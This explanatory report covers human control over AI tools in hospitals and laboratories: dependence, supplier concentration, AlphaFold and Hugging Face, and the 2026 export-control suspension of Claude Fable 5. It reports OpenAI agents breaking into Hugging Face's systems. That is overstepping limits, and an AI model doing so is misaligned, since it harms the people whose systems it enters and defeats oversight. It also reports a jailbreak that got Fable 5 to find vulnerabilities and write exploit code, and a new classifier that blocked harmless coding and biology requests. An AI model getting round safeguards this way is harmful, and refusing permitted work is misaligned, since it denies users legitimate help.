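# Human Control over AI-Dependent Science and Medicine: Single Points of Failure and Their Remedies

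## Dependence, single points of failure and what control requires

Human control over AI-dependent science and medicine is the ability of doctors, researchers and regulators to direct the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use, correct them when they err, and keep working if the systems become unavailable. In hospitals, software now flags suspicious scans, predicts which patients will get worse and writes up consultations. In laboratories, it helps choose experiments, and in some laboratories it runs them. Outside companies supply much of this software, so an institution can lose it because of another organization's decision or failure. Staff can also come to rely on the software so much that they no longer catch its mistakes or manage without it.

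A tool becomes infrastructure once people arrange other work around it. In medicine, this infrastructure includes AI-enabled devices (such as software that marks a possible bleed on a head scan), note-taking tools that record a consultation and draft the clinical note, and decision-support tools that suggest a diagnosis or summarise the literature. Many of them reach the clinician through the electronic health record (EHR), the platform on which a hospital keeps its orders, results and notes. Regulators now use AI too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises drugs and medical devices, has launched internal AI tools to shorten its scientific reviews, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows*. In research, the infrastructure includes shared scientific databases, models that predict such things as a protein's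 shape from its sequence, research agents (AI systems that search papers, write code and analyse data over many steps with little supervision) and automated laboratories, where software schedules robots that do the bench work. Databases and health-record platforms are included even though they may contain no AI, because the AI tools stop working when they do.

### A hospital and a laboratory

At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, generative AI drafts radiology reports, which a radiologist then reviews. The tools, which arrived in 2024, have cut review times and helped the hospital handle a growing volume of scans, according to *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

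Now imagine a different hospital, some years further along, that has used the drafting tool to accept more scans without hiring more radiologists. It depends on the tool, because losing it would seriously reduce the quantity or quality of the work. A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can do its work in time, so whether the tool is one depends on how long the scans can wait. Routine outpatient scans can wait a day while radiologists dictate the reports themselves, but if every scan has to pass through the tool, even an hour's failure would delay the scan of a suspected stroke too long. The hospital's fallback is whatever takes over in that hour: radiologists who can still report from scratch, enough of them on duty, and a rule about which scans go first.

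A hypothetical laboratory shows the difference between dependence and a single point of failure. A group that designs enzymes sends its candidate sequences to a prediction model on a company's servers, and the model picks the two hundred that a robot will make and test overnight. Then the company closes the service. The robot, reagents and staff are ready, but there are no selected candidates to make. If nobody can choose candidates another way before the cell cultures spoil, the model was a single point of failure. If an experienced enzymologist can choose twenty by hand, the work continues at a tenth of the pace, so the group depended on the model but it was not a single point of failure. A second model on the group's own computers would be a better fallback, provided that somebody had already compared its choices with those of the first, because checking an untested substitute may take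 longer than the cultures will last.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right or technical means to stop, change or overrule a system. The imagined hospital keeps formal control of its drafting tool because it can switch the tool off at any time. Effective control is harder to keep, because people must be able to notice that the system is wrong, judge the error, stop or change the system, and carry on without it.

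If the tool begins to miss one kind of fracture, somebody has to look at the scans independently of its drafts to notice. Judging the error takes enough skill to know what the reports should have said, and some way of finding out how many past reports share the fault. Stopping the tool takes a person with the authority to do so, while changing it will usually take the supplier, since few hospitals can retrain a model themselves. The right to stop the tool is of very little use without the fourth ability, which is to keep reporting scans without it. A department that is excellent at spotting errors but has no spare radiologists may find the fault and leave the tool running, because the backlog looks worse than the missed fractures.

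The enzyme group, by contrast, has no say over when the company retires its model, so it has little formal control over the service. With a tested substitute ready, though, it would lose only an afternoon of work when that happens.

People can therefore lose control in two ways. The system may become unavailable because the supplier has an outage, ends the product, or cuts off a customer. Or the system may remain available but become impractical to give up, because staff have lost the skill to work without it (deskilling), their posts have been cut from the budget, or too many other tools depend on it. This second kind of loss is slower and harder to notice than a sudden withdrawal, and it may go unnoticed until somebody tries to overrule the system and can't. Both problems get worse as dependence deepens, and a working fallback helps with both, but some remedies for one aggravate the other.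 For example, a long contract with guaranteed access protects a hospital against withdrawal but may make it harder to replace a tool that it should no longer use.

### The other meaning of "loss of control"

Writers on AI safety mostly use "loss of control" for a different event, in which an AI system acts against its operators or beyond their reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no agreed one. The definitions generally describe people losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in increasingly capable AI systems, but they differ on how capable such a system must be and whether people could ever regain control.

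Stix and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control with two axes, severity and persistence, instead of a single definition. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and possibly very costly, but feasible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control follows the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.

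A company's withdrawal of a diagnostic model fits badly on this scale, however many patients it affects, because Stix and colleagues look for the trigger in the AI system itself, in either misalignment (the system pursues goals its operators did not intend) or malfunction. Withdrawing a model involves neither, and although an outage might count as a malfunction, it hardly puts the system beyond anyone's direction. They also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, including the gradual kind, in which people's influence shrinks as AI takes over more of society's work.

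Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control over the sunrise. The definition depends on whether people can achieve their goals, rather than on whether they control a particular thing. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose goal is a correct report within the hour has lost control when it can no longer produce one, regardless of what the AI is doing. Chin and colleagues conclude more generally that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far short of superintelligence can cause this loss.

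Chin and colleagues break control into four aspects. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals. Their means of control must include a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Those means must also have "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback) for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the parts must agree sufficiently with those of the whole. The four abilities of effective control fit this scheme fairly well. Noticing, judging and stopping correspond to sensing, deciding and intervening, applied to the AI tool. Carrying on without the tool depends on variety, since a hospital with only one way of reporting scans cannot report them if that way fails. Chin and colleagues count deskilling among the ways AI reduces variety, along with staff cuts made in the false belief that AI can replace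 the staff.

This definition is broad enough that a flood or a strike can also take away control. It therefore needs some measure of which losses are grave, and the two axes of Stix and colleagues can serve even where their triggers do not apply. A morning without note-taking software scores low on both. A country short of people who can read scans unaided would score high on persistence, because training a radiologist takes years. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody. A company that withdraws a model exercises control over it while its customers lose control of their own work.

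### How widespread the reliance is

The FDA publishes a list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, of products it has authorised for the US market. It last updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to its device centre's *CDRH New* page. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) counts 1,614 entries in that version. Only 42 date from before 2016. The agency authorised 335 in 2025 and another 181 in the first half of 2026.

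The number of AI devices the FDA has authorised is an uncertain guide to dependence. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company press release on its founder's study of the FDA's list, acknowledges that authorisation permits a device's sale but does not show that any hospital uses it. The list also omits much of the infrastructure. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that US law does not count software as a device if it serves as a patient record, handles a facility's administration, or provides decision support that meets certain criteria, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its advice. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind the tools that doctors have recently adopted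 fastest.

Surveys of hospitals come closer to measuring actual use. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI, which sorts patients or gives them a risk score, inside their health records. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI that year and a further 24.7% planned to start within a year. A later study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, suggests that the order has since reversed. Note-taking tools account for part of the rise. By June 2025, 62.6% of hospitals using Epic's health-record system had adopted one, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*.

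The figures are higher still among individual doctors. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November 2026 more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, a networking company for doctors, said they used AI every day. People who answer a survey about AI may well be keener on it than their colleagues. Census Bureau data, which Kent Applied charts in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, put AI use at only 27.6% in early autumn 2026, but they count businesses instead of doctors and include social assistance as well as health care.

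AI tools are harder to count in science than in medicine. Laboratories do not need marketing authorisation for prediction models or research agents they use only for research, so science has no equivalent of the FDA's list.

### Why institutions take the tools up

Dependence forms because the tools help, and one of the clearer measurements of that help comes from Denmark. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) studied a system that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks possible growths on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. From October 2022 to March 2023, four hospital centres alternated between two weeks with the system and two weeks without it. Across 795 patients,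 the rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it, a difference of one patient in eight, and the procedures took no longer.

Alternating weeks make the groups less reliably comparable than randomizing each patient, and the two groups did differ: doctors had referred 27% of the patients in the non-AI group on suspicion of cancer, against 17% in the AI group. But the gain was still present among the patients who came through screening, 160 in each group, where the rate rose from 58.1% to 74.4%. Lagström and colleagues found no significant gain for endoscopists who had done 1,000 or fewer colonoscopies, probably because these doctors and nurses performed only 149 of the procedures. Their rate rose by 11 percentage points, close to the experts' 13. A more serious reservation is that the significant increase was confined to adenomas of 1 to 5 millimetres, while the counts of larger ones barely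 differed.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect of losing the system. A clinic at 59% with the software will fall back to about 47% when the software fails, provided its endoscopists are still as good unaided as they were before. The trial cannot establish whether they would be, because its endoscopists returned to unaided work every two weeks and had little chance to get out of practice.

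Other benefits are financial. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, overturned 3% more insurance denials after it adopted AI tools for drafting appeals, worth an estimated $12 million a year, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Becker's Hospital Review. There is much less evidence that patients live longer or stay healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. According to the Congressional Research Service, most AI devices reach the US market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Lunde lists this route among the reasons so few developers run trials of patient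 outcomes. A hospital can therefore come to depend on a tool for its speed or revenue without anyone knowing how losing it would affect patients.

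## Where science and medicine rely on the same few suppliers

A hospital contracts with one company for an AI tool. That company usually rents computing power from a second, sends queries to a model trained by a third, and accesses patients' data through a record system from a fourth. The hospital depends on all four, though it may not know the names of two of them. Research groups are in much the same position, and they often rely on the same companies as hospitals at the bottom of the supply chain.

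### The layers of the supply chain

The lowest layer is chips. Nvidia, a US company, has more than half of the market for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Its competitors include AMD and Google, which designs its own chips with Broadcom. Buyers who switch between them still depend on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the advanced chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google.

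Most hospitals and many laboratories rent these chips from a cloud provider. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the worldwide market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The estimate covers every industry, so the shares among hospitals could be quite different. Universities also run their own supercomputers, but Nvidia now supplies some of the software for these as well as the chips. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that some AI specialists worried about keeping access to the software. Nvidia has promised to keep it open.

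The next layer is foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known suppliers of models that customers reach over the internet. Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia are among those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Market shares in medicine are hardest to establish at this layer, because a hospital often knows only the vendor that sold it the finished product. Scientists use the same general models, along with specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

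Three companies dominate the market for hospital health-record systems in the United States. Epic had 43.7% of acute-care hospitals in 2025, Oracle Health 21.9% and Meditech 14.7%, according to figures from the research firm KLAS in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital EHR market share leaders in 2025, by category* (2026). Epic leads among academic medical centres and children's hospitals, Meditech among standalone hospitals with 26 to 200 beds, and Oracle Health among the smallest. Epic's customers tend to be large, so its share of beds is higher than its share of hospitals. HIT Consultant reported that it had 54.9% of beds at the end of 2024. Other countries may differ, since KLAS found that health systems worldwide were favouring local vendors (Pennic, *KLAS Releases Global Hospital EHR Market Share 2026 Report*, 2026).

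Hospitals are also merging their own record systems. Northwell Health in New York is replacing more than 30 separate systems across 28 hospitals with Epic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. Door County Medical Center in Wisconsin got Epic through a bigger neighbour, Hospital Sisters Health System. A small hospital that does this may then depend on the neighbour as well as Epic.

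The application layer has many more suppliers, but in medicine most of their products work through the record platform. More than 2,500 outside applications exchange data through Epic's public interfaces, the company said in TechTarget's *Epic controls 42% of the US EHR market*. One of them is Abridge, an AI scribe, or note-taking tool. Abridge joined an Epic partner programme in 2023, which gave over a third of US hospitals immediate access to the tool. Epic launched its own scribe in February 2026, so Abridge now competes with the company whose platform it needs. Science has no single platform like this, and its research agents and laboratory software come from universities, start-ups and the model developers.

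The last layer is data and the sites that host models. A hospital keeps most of its data in its record platform. Scientists share public archives, such as the Protein Data Bank, and publish many of their models on one company's website, Hugging Face.

### How to find a single point of failure

To find out which suppliers could stop its work, a hospital needs to draw its dependencies as a graph rather than just list them. The graph has a node for each component and an arrow from each component to whatever it needs. The hospital starts with the service it wants to protect, such as a finished consultation note within the hour, and follows the arrows from there. If either of two components would do, it marks them as alternatives. Then it crosses out one node at a time and checks whether it could still provide the service. If it could not, that node is a single point of failure.

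Each arrow in a dependency diagram needs a label showing how long work can continue without the component. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips, those already in data centres would keep working, and hospitals might notice nothing for a year, whereas they would notice a cloud provider's failure within seconds.

Suppose a hospital buys a scribe, a triage tool that suggests which patients to see first, and a coding tool that turns notes into billing codes, each from a different vendor. The scribe runs on one cloud and the other two run on another. All three send their text to the same foundation model, which its developer offers on both clouds, and all three exchange data with the hospital's record system.

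| Component that fails | Scribe | Triage tool | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe's vendor | Stops | Works | Works |
| First cloud | Stops | Works | Works |
| Second cloud | Works | Stops | Stops |
| Foundation model | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Record system | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The hospital has three suppliers, but all three rely on the same foundation model to read and write text. The hospital probably already knew it depended on the record system, since it chose and paid for that itself, but none of its contracts mention the foundation model.

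Suppose, for illustration, that any one model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the three tools used three different models that failed independently, at least one tool would be down for about 131 hours a year, but all three would be down together for only about four seconds. If the tools shared one model, the hospital would lose all three at once for about 44 hours a year. Those fewer hours could be harder to manage, because a hospital can usually find staff to cover for one missing tool but may not have enough to cover for three. A fault in the shared model may also cause all three tools to make the same mistake about the same patient.

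To find a supplier that several of its products share, a hospital has to ask each vendor which model its product uses, who hosts it, and what the vendor would switch to if it failed. If a vendor has already tested a second model, the first need not be a single point of failure. The answers go out of date quickly because a vendor can switch models without any change visible to the hospital.

### Measuring concentration

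Economists usually measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the companies' squared market shares in percent. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The index ranges from near zero, for a market with many small companies, to 10,000 for a market with only one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the government's rules for judging mergers, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which includes a market split equally among five companies, with an index of 2,000.

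For US hospital records in 2025, the five largest vendors (the three above, plus TruBridge at 7.6% and Altera at 2.9%) give:

43.7² + 21.9² + 14.7² + 7.6² + 2.9² ≈ 1,910 + 480 + 216 + 58 + 8 = 2,672

The remaining vendors are too small to add more than a few dozen points to the index. Epic's share alone puts it above the 1,800 threshold. The index is about 3,680 when the 2024 shares are measured by beds instead of hospitals, which is a better guide to how many patients one supplier's failure could affect.

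The index for the cloud market is much lower, at about 1,350 with the smaller companies' shares from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), so the market is not highly concentrated by the government's standard. Regulators use the index to judge whether customers have a choice of supplier, but a hospital whose tools all run on one cloud can have many suppliers to choose from when it buys and still be unable to switch during an outage. The index also depends on which layer one counts. If the hospital with three tools spends equally on them, its index is 3,333 when it counts vendors and 10,000 when it counts foundation models.

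### Protein structures: a public archive and a private model

A protein's three-dimensional shape largely determines what it does, and finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free archive in which researchers have deposited experimentally determined structures since 1971. AlphaFold 2 also needs public collections of protein sequences for each prediction, because it compares the protein with related ones from other species. Their sequences differ slightly, and two positions that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

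If the PDB closed tomorrow, existing copies of AlphaFold would still make predictions, because the model's parameters already store what it extracted from the archive during training. Later, however, developers would have no steady supply of new structures for training the next model, and researchers would lose the shared experimental results they use to check predictions. Changing to another model would not help much, since AlphaFold's main competitors were also trained on the PDB. The archive is therefore close to a single point of failure for the field over a decade, though not for an individual laboratory in the short term. Partner organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan all hold copies, which protects the files, but copies cannot replace the trained staff and steady public funding needed to check each new structure.

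DeepMind sets the terms for using the model itself and has changed them from version to version. In 2021 it published the code and parameters of AlphaFold 2. It limited the parameters to non-commercial use until early 2022, then allowed any use. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research centre, it built a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. A laboratory that downloaded AlphaFold 2 can run it for as long as its computers work.

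AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs, came out in May 2024 with much tighter restrictions. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* without releasing the code. Outside researchers could use it only through a website, with a daily limit and no commercial use. Hundreds of them signed an open letter objecting that they could not properly check the work or build on it. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and began giving the parameters to academics who applied for them, again for non-commercial use only.

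The enzyme group imagined earlier, which sends its sequences to a company's servers, would have more control if it ran AlphaFold 2 on its own machines than if it relied on the AlphaFold 3 website. With its own copy of AlphaFold 2, it could ignore any later change of terms. With the website, it would have no copy to fall back on, and if it were a company, it could not use the site for its business at all. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere have since built open models of the same kind, such as Boltz-1, which companies may use too. The critics still have a point that the best model became harder to use even though public money paid for much of the data used to train it. DeepMind broke no rule, because the PDB lets anyone use its data for any purpose. Without DeepMind's staff and computers, biologists might also have waited much longer for predictions this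 good.

### Hugging Face and its buyer

Hugging Face is the main website for publishing and downloading open-weight models. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and said that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. The sale has not gone through yet, but in December Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

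A laboratory that has saved a model from Hugging Face can keep using it if the site goes down. An outage could disrupt software that downloads the model every time it starts, and could cut off access to models that nobody has stored elsewhere. Hugging Face is therefore a single point of failure for only some of its users, and a laboratory can stop being one of them in an afternoon by saving copies. It would be harder to replace the site as the place where researchers find new models and check that they have the right version. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so both the site's security and its ownership matter to users.

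Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. The announcement sets no end date for the promise, but it names nobody who could enforce it. Commentators cited by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could keep its word and still gain an advantage by arranging for models on the site to run fastest on its own chips. A university with AMD hardware could then use the same models as everyone else but would get worse performance from them.

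US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by NDTV. The HHI is not much use for answering that question. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares in the same market. Hugging Face has no share of the chip market, so the purchase would not increase concentration there, but it would put two layers of the supply chain under one owner.

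There are reasons to welcome the sale. An S&P Global analyst said in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale", and Nvidia already contributes more open models and data to the site than anyone else. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia himself. But according to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026), he had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and he has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

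Critics of science's reliance on for-profit infrastructure worry that researchers will organise their work around a free service, and that the company running it will then sell it, restrict it or find it too expensive. This worries them more than any one owner's intentions. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reported that Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, wondered how Nvidia would make a business out of other people's models and data. If it can't, Hugging Face's future will depend on how useful it is to Nvidia in other ways. Public ownership wouldn't guarantee a service's future either, because governments also cut budgets. But a licence like AlphaFold 2's protects users under any owner, because it lets them keep what they have already downloaded.

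### Why concentration arises, and the case for it

Science and medicine rely on the same few suppliers largely because of economies of scale. Training a large model or building a data centre costs a great deal before the first customer arrives, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so companies with many customers can spread the initial cost more thinly than a newcomer can. Similarly, websites such as Hugging Face grow because researchers publish where other researchers will look.

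Integration with the health record also steers hospitals toward the same few suppliers. In the TechTarget article on Epic, Zachary Tisch of Pivot Point Consulting, a health-technology consultancy, described an "Epic-first" habit among health systems. Epic's new tools already fit the staff's routine, so hospitals find them easier to buy and install than a competitor's, even if the competitor's are better. Replacing the record platform is a much bigger undertaking. According to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*, 40% fewer hospitals made such a decision in 2025 than in 2024, and the only two large health systems that chose a platform for their whole organisation both chose Epic.

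Validation makes it harder to switch suppliers. A careful hospital tests a new tool on its own patients before relying on it, because a model that works well elsewhere may work badly on different scanners or a different population. It then has to train staff and watch for errors in the first months. Another tool from a current supplier may need just as much clinical testing, but the hospital can skip a new security review and data connection. A laboratory that changes its prediction model has to repeat enough old work to know that its results are still comparable.

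Gatekeeping may also keep science and medicine reliant on a few suppliers. Particle Health, a company that gathers medical records from different systems, sued Epic in September 2024, claiming that Epic had used its power over records to keep Particle out of a new market. Epic maintains that patients and their care providers decide who gets the data.

The arguments for large suppliers include safety as well as convenience. Tisch pointed out that each additional vendor adds more systems that handle patient data and need protecting. A large company can also afford security staff at night and a spare data centre in another region, which a start-up with twenty employees probably cannot. Common standards also reduce repeated work. Tisch estimated that about 90% of the work of connecting a product to one Epic hospital carries over to the next. These points are based on an expert's judgements and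 plausible reasoning rather than a measured comparison of how often large and small suppliers fail.

Large suppliers can fail too. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which handled insurance claims for a large part of the US health system. This was an ordinary IT failure, unrelated to AI. But a hospital that replaces one large supplier with several small ones may gain nothing if they all use the same foundation model, and it would have more companies to check and more connections to secure.

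## How a provider or a government can withdraw a model

A supplier or a government can withdraw a model that still works well, even if the hospital or laboratory using it has done nothing wrong. The supplier may no longer want to pay for the servers. Its government may impose an export control, which restricts what companies can send abroad or share with foreigners. The customer's own government may impose a procurement ban, which forbids public bodies to use the supplier.

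| Way of losing the model | Who decides | Notice in a known case | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | The supplier's government | None for users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Settle refunds and the return of data, but not keep the model running |
| Procurement ban | The customer's government | A weekend for staff at the US health department in early 2026 | Let the customer leave early and get help with moving |
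| Retirement | The provider | Three days for Codex, an OpenAI coding model, in 2023 | Fix a minimum notice period |
| Safety pause | The provider, sometimes under government pressure | Often none | Require prompt warning and a substitute |
| New owner or terms | The provider or its buyer | Varies | Hold the old terms until the contract ends |

A contract cannot make a supplier break the law. Most agreements with AI providers let them suspend the service to comply with regulation, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. When a government orders a model withdrawn, the contract therefore mostly determines who bears the cost. It can do more to constrain the supplier's own choices, such as when to retire a model. But hospitals usually sign with the vendor of a finished product, and that vendor can safely promise only as much notice as the model's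 developer has promised it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

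At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

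The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian researcher on a visa in Boston but not an American doctor in London. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, warned that the restriction could also extend to a company's internal tools and automated agents that call the models on a foreign employee's behalf. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. All its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8.

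The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations but left Fable 5 restricted. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

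Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds a little later.

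Fable 5 behaved slightly differently than before. Anthropic had added a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that some users had basic biology questions blocked too. These complaints are anecdotal, and Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions from the start. Still, a laboratory that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to repeat at least some of its tests in July, because Opus 4.8 might now answer some of its questions.

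### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

Lutnick gave no explanation in his letter. David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science advisers, defended the order in a public post. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that raised serious national security concerns, and that Fable without its guardrails was simply Mythos, which Anthropic itself had promoted as dangerous (quoted in Willing, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

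Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

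Mishcon de Reya found this defence hard to square with Anthropic's earlier warnings about how dangerous Mythos was. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards worked and the jailbreak reached only harmless abilities, as Anthropic claims. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and they cover only the technique Amazon reported, so they cannot rule out a broader jailbreak that nobody had found yet. The government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether a worldwide shutdown was proportionate.

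### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The order also raised the legal question of whether using a model remotely counts as an export, which matters to every foreign hospital using an American model. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back, but never receives a copy of it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had previously told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department did not already have it.

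Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for the concern behind that rule, but knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in every country.

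The government's best argument may be distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works well enough, access to the answers begins to resemble access to the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Export rules already exempt sharing a program's machine-readable code with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

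No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the suit once it had the model back, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore try this again, and a hospital that lost a model this way would probably get it back sooner through negotiation than through a judgment.

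### What hospitals and researchers lost

According to Willing, Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, wrote after the shutdown that British researchers had been studying the model and that "British hospitals were piloting it". Nolan (2026) repeated his claim in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, and The Next Web went further, stating that hospitals had built Fable 5 into their workflows. None of them named a hospital or research group, and there is no known measurement of delayed care or lost research.

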